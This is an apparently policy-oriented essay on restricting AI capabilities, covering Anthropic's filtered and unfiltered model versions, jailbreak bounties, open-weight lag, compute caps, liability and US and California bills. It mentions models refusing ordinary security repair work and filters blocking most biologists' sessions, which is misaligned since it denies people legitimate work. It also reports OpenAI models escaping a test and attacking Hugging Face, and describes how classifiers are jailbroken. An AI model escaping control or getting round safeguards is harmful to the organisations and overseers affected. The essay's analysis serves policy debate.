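David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, used the incident to argue that limits only make American models less competitive. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he also claimed that Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. A customer whose model refuses ordinary repair work may move its other work elsewhere too. Chinese models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026), so customers have alternatives, though many more probably choose these models for their price and easy customisation than because of refusals.

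Most users would hardly notice a missing capability in these fields. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of those requests were harmless. But the average can be low even when a few people lose a lot. Suppose biologists account for 20 of every 1,000 sessions, and the filters intervene in 18 of those and in 20 of the other 980. The overall intervention rate is 3.8%, but the rate for biologists is 90%. Something like this may have happened when Fable 5 came out, because Anthropic redirected most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

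Some buyers would choose a limited system for ordinary commercial reasons. A hospital that wants software to read scans has no use for a model that can also write exploits, and a small specialized model may cost less to run. Limited systems work best for tasks with a fixed form. Buyers who want a system to take over a whole job will want more breadth and autonomy, and this commercial pressure underlies Branwen's argument that tools become agents.

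### Withholding the ability or the access to it

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. When Anthropic launched them in June 2026, separate AI systems called classifiers checked requests to Fable 5. If a request concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. The same happened if someone seemed to be collecting Fable 5's answers to train a competing model. Approved cyberdefenders got Mythos 5, without the cyber filters. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cyber filters still on. With GRAM, developers could offer a similar choice of versions by removing modules from the model itself.

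Sending risky requests to a weaker model offers some protection because that model may lack the ability to carry them out. Opus 4.8 couldn't reason well enough to complete the most dangerous requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), so an attacker who tricked it gained less than one who tricked Fable 5. This protection lasts only while the fallback model stays weak, and the next Opus model was far better at writing exploits.

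| What happens | Ability kept, access restricted | Ability left out of the model |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker gets past the filters | The attacker has the full ability | The attacker finds little to use |
| Someone steals the weights | The thief has the full ability at once | The thief has to train the model in the missing field |
| An approved user turns out to be an attacker | The user has the full ability | The user finds little, unless the developer also offers a full version |
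| A specialist has a legitimate need | The specialist can apply for access | The specialist needs a different model |

The right-hand column assumes that the ability is really missing. Opus 5 is a poor example, because Anthropic seems to have left out only the last stage of cyberattack training. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned protein models cheaply, which suggests that even models trained on well-filtered data may delay a thief only briefly, though the thief would still need the right data and some skill. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5 immediately, because Fable 5's filters are separate programs that the thief could leave out.

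Fable 5's filters were hard to get past. Anthropic offered rewards for a universal jailbreak, a method that lets someone use a model as though it had no safeguards, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, so it tries to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch the attackers first. To help catch them, it keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. A developer would have less reason to keep such records if its model lacked the dangerous abilities.

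When the safeguards fail, honest users can lose access to the model as well as their privacy. On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to both models because of a US export-control directive. According to Forlini, the government had received reports of a jailbreak in Fable 5's cyber filters. Every customer therefore lost the whole model because one part of its protection was weak. The suspension was temporary, since Hugging Face tried a Fable model about a month later. The government also initially asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 Sol model until the company gave assurances about its own cyber filters.

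Developers of biological models such as Evo 2 and ESM3-open have more often left the capability out, because they publish the weights and anyone could run the model without the filters around it. Developers who keep their weights private can either leave the capability out or restrict access to it, and restricting access lets them sell it to approved customers.

Restrictions on customers don't cover a developer's own use of its models. The agent that attacked Hugging Face turned out to be a combination of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. Removing the models' hacking skills would have limited them even in internal use, but a company that wants to measure those skills is unlikely to remove them first.

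### When open models catch up

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. These figures measure different things, partly because some of the best open models in that period were American. Both predate Mythos Preview, which brought a large jump in April 2026, so the gap may have widened. They describe general ability, but the lag in a withheld skill could be shorter if an open-weight developer trained for that skill directly.

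The time gained by one developer's restraint depends on what others release. Suppose a developer could release an exploit-writing model in January but chooses to leave that skill out. A rival releases a model in March that would have matched it at writing exploits, with filters around it, and an open-weight model reaches the same level in August.

- An attacker who can't get past filters has to wait until August. Compared with a January release without filters, the restraint gains seven months. Compared with a January release behind good filters, it gains nothing.
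- An attacker who can get past filters has the skill in March. The restraint gains two months in either comparison.

So withholding the capability adds most to protection against skilled attackers, and only until another developer gives them the same capability. A single company can do little to extend that period. In the example, a law covering every American developer would prevent the March release, but a foreign company could still release the August model.

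A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to cyberdefenders and makers of critical software in April, two months before it released Fable 5 to the public. A flaw they fixed in May is gone by the time an open model can find it in the autumn, provided that people install the update. In biology, a short delay probably helps less, because society can't develop vaccines and improve ventilation as quickly as a company can fix a program.

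Withholding a skill might also lengthen the lag, because competitors can't copy a skill from a model that doesn't have it. If the model has the skill but filters block its use, those filters have to stop copying as well as direct misuse. Anthropic has detected large-scale attempts to train competing models on Claude's answers, and worries that imitators could release near-frontier abilities without adequate safeguards.

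Governments could instead restrict the open models. But Sacks accuses the leading closed companies of wanting the government "to eliminate their open source competition". Such a restriction would also have deprived Hugging Face of the tool it used, and no government can recall weights that people abroad have already downloaded.

### Compute limits and liability

Existing state laws leave developers free to choose how capable their models are. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

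Aguirre wants hard limits on computing power: at most $10^{27}$ operations to train a system and $10^{20}$ operations per second to run it. The second number is very large. A model that uses 500 billion parameters for each token needs roughly two operations per parameter, or $10^{12}$ per token, so the limit would allow

$$\frac{10^{20}}{10^{12}} = 10^{8}$$

tokens per second. That is 100 million tokens, enough for a million copies working at 100 tokens per second each.

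Below these limits, Aguirre would use liability to push developers towards narrower systems. If a system combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence, its developer would face strict liability, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Liability would also be joint, so victims could claim the full amount from any of the companies responsible. A system that lacked at least one of the three properties would face lighter rules, so an oracle could qualify for them as well as a narrow system.

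A regulator can check compliance with the compute limits by monitoring chips and data centres, but the amount of computation isn't a measure of how broad a system is. A huge weather model could exceed the limit while a small general model stayed below it. More immediately, by Kaplan's figures, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than a tenth of Aguirre's limit to train. To affect such models, the limit would have to be much lower and keep falling as algorithms improved. Sacks's complaint about competitiveness would apply to any limit that bound only American companies, and Aguirre's answer is an international agreement that includes China.

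Liability doesn't depend on one number, because a court can examine the system after it has done harm. But a catastrophe could cost far more than the system's developer owns. A company worth $100 billion can lose no more from a $10 trillion claim than from a $100 billion one, so the law would deter it less than the size of the harm suggests. Requiring insurance could help, because insurers would want to know how general a system was before anyone used it.

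### Banning superintelligence and exempting tools

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it described as AI that significantly outperforms all people on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it. In the same statement, the institute welcomed AI tools that could improve health and prosperity.

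This definition clearly exempts AlphaFold, since predicting protein shapes is a single task. It would be harder to apply to a general model with a few odd gaps in its abilities. A system that was superhuman at science, persuasion and hacking but bad at counting objects in pictures might not outperform people on "essentially all" tasks, though it could be extremely dangerous. The ban also applies to development, so a regulator would have to forecast what a training run will produce. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that nobody could turn such a vague statement into policy.

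Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have introduced a bill in the U.S. Congress called the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would first have the Department of Energy test advanced systems as AI moves towards "human-level capabilities in virtually all domains", and assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licences or a new agency. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, praises the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* for taking the danger seriously, and points out that even nationalisation is among the options. Congress would decide later which systems to prohibit and which to exempt.

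### Limiting the pace

The SAFE AI Act would let the US government limit how fast AI improves. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives published an outline of the bill in November 2026. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), stresses emergency powers to stop dangerous models and describes the bill as a minimum that states could exceed.

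A discussion draft followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as the strongest of three serious proposals before Congress. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties, which covers a rogue agent more clearly than a model that does what a criminal asks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could also require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what they put into developing models.

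Regulators could limit growth in capability without defining "narrow", but they would need a stable measure of capability. Between July and December, Anthropic's recalculations of its own index raised Mythos 5's score by more than 8 points, although the model's weights hadn't changed. Under a limit of, say, 10 points a year, those recalculations alone would use up most of the allowance. A limit on overall growth could also allow a jump in one dangerous skill, like the one in Opus 5's exploit writing, so CAISI would need separate limits for the abilities that worry it most.

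The effect on withheld capabilities would depend on how evaluators test. If they test the product that customers use, filters will probably be the cheapest way to pass. If they turn the filters off, as Anthropic did when it measured Opus 5's cyber skills, a developer might have to remove the ability or show that its weights are secure.

Hashim and colleagues object mainly to the timetable. The emergency powers would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months. If open models trail by seven months, they could reach today's best level and then improve for another 11 months before the rules applied. The rival bills are weaker on this point because neither directly addresses the pace of development. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a release, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Anthropic had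 circulated a milder draft of its own, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

California's SB 27, introduced in December 2026, proposes a more concrete way to slow development. From April 2027, it would cap the share of computing power that a very large developer may use for frontier AI research and development. For a set period after finishing a model, the developer also couldn't use it to automate that research. The bill would still allow testing, safety work and sales to customers during that period. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* because they think it could meaningfully slow AI development. They also advised one of the bill's co-sponsoring organisations.

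It is easy to check whether a company is a very large developer. It must have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and trained at least one model with more than $10^{25}$ operations. This threshold would include more models than Aguirre's, but both measure scale instead of breadth. A small company that trained only biological models would probably fall below both of SB 27's limits, even if one of its models could design a dangerous virus.
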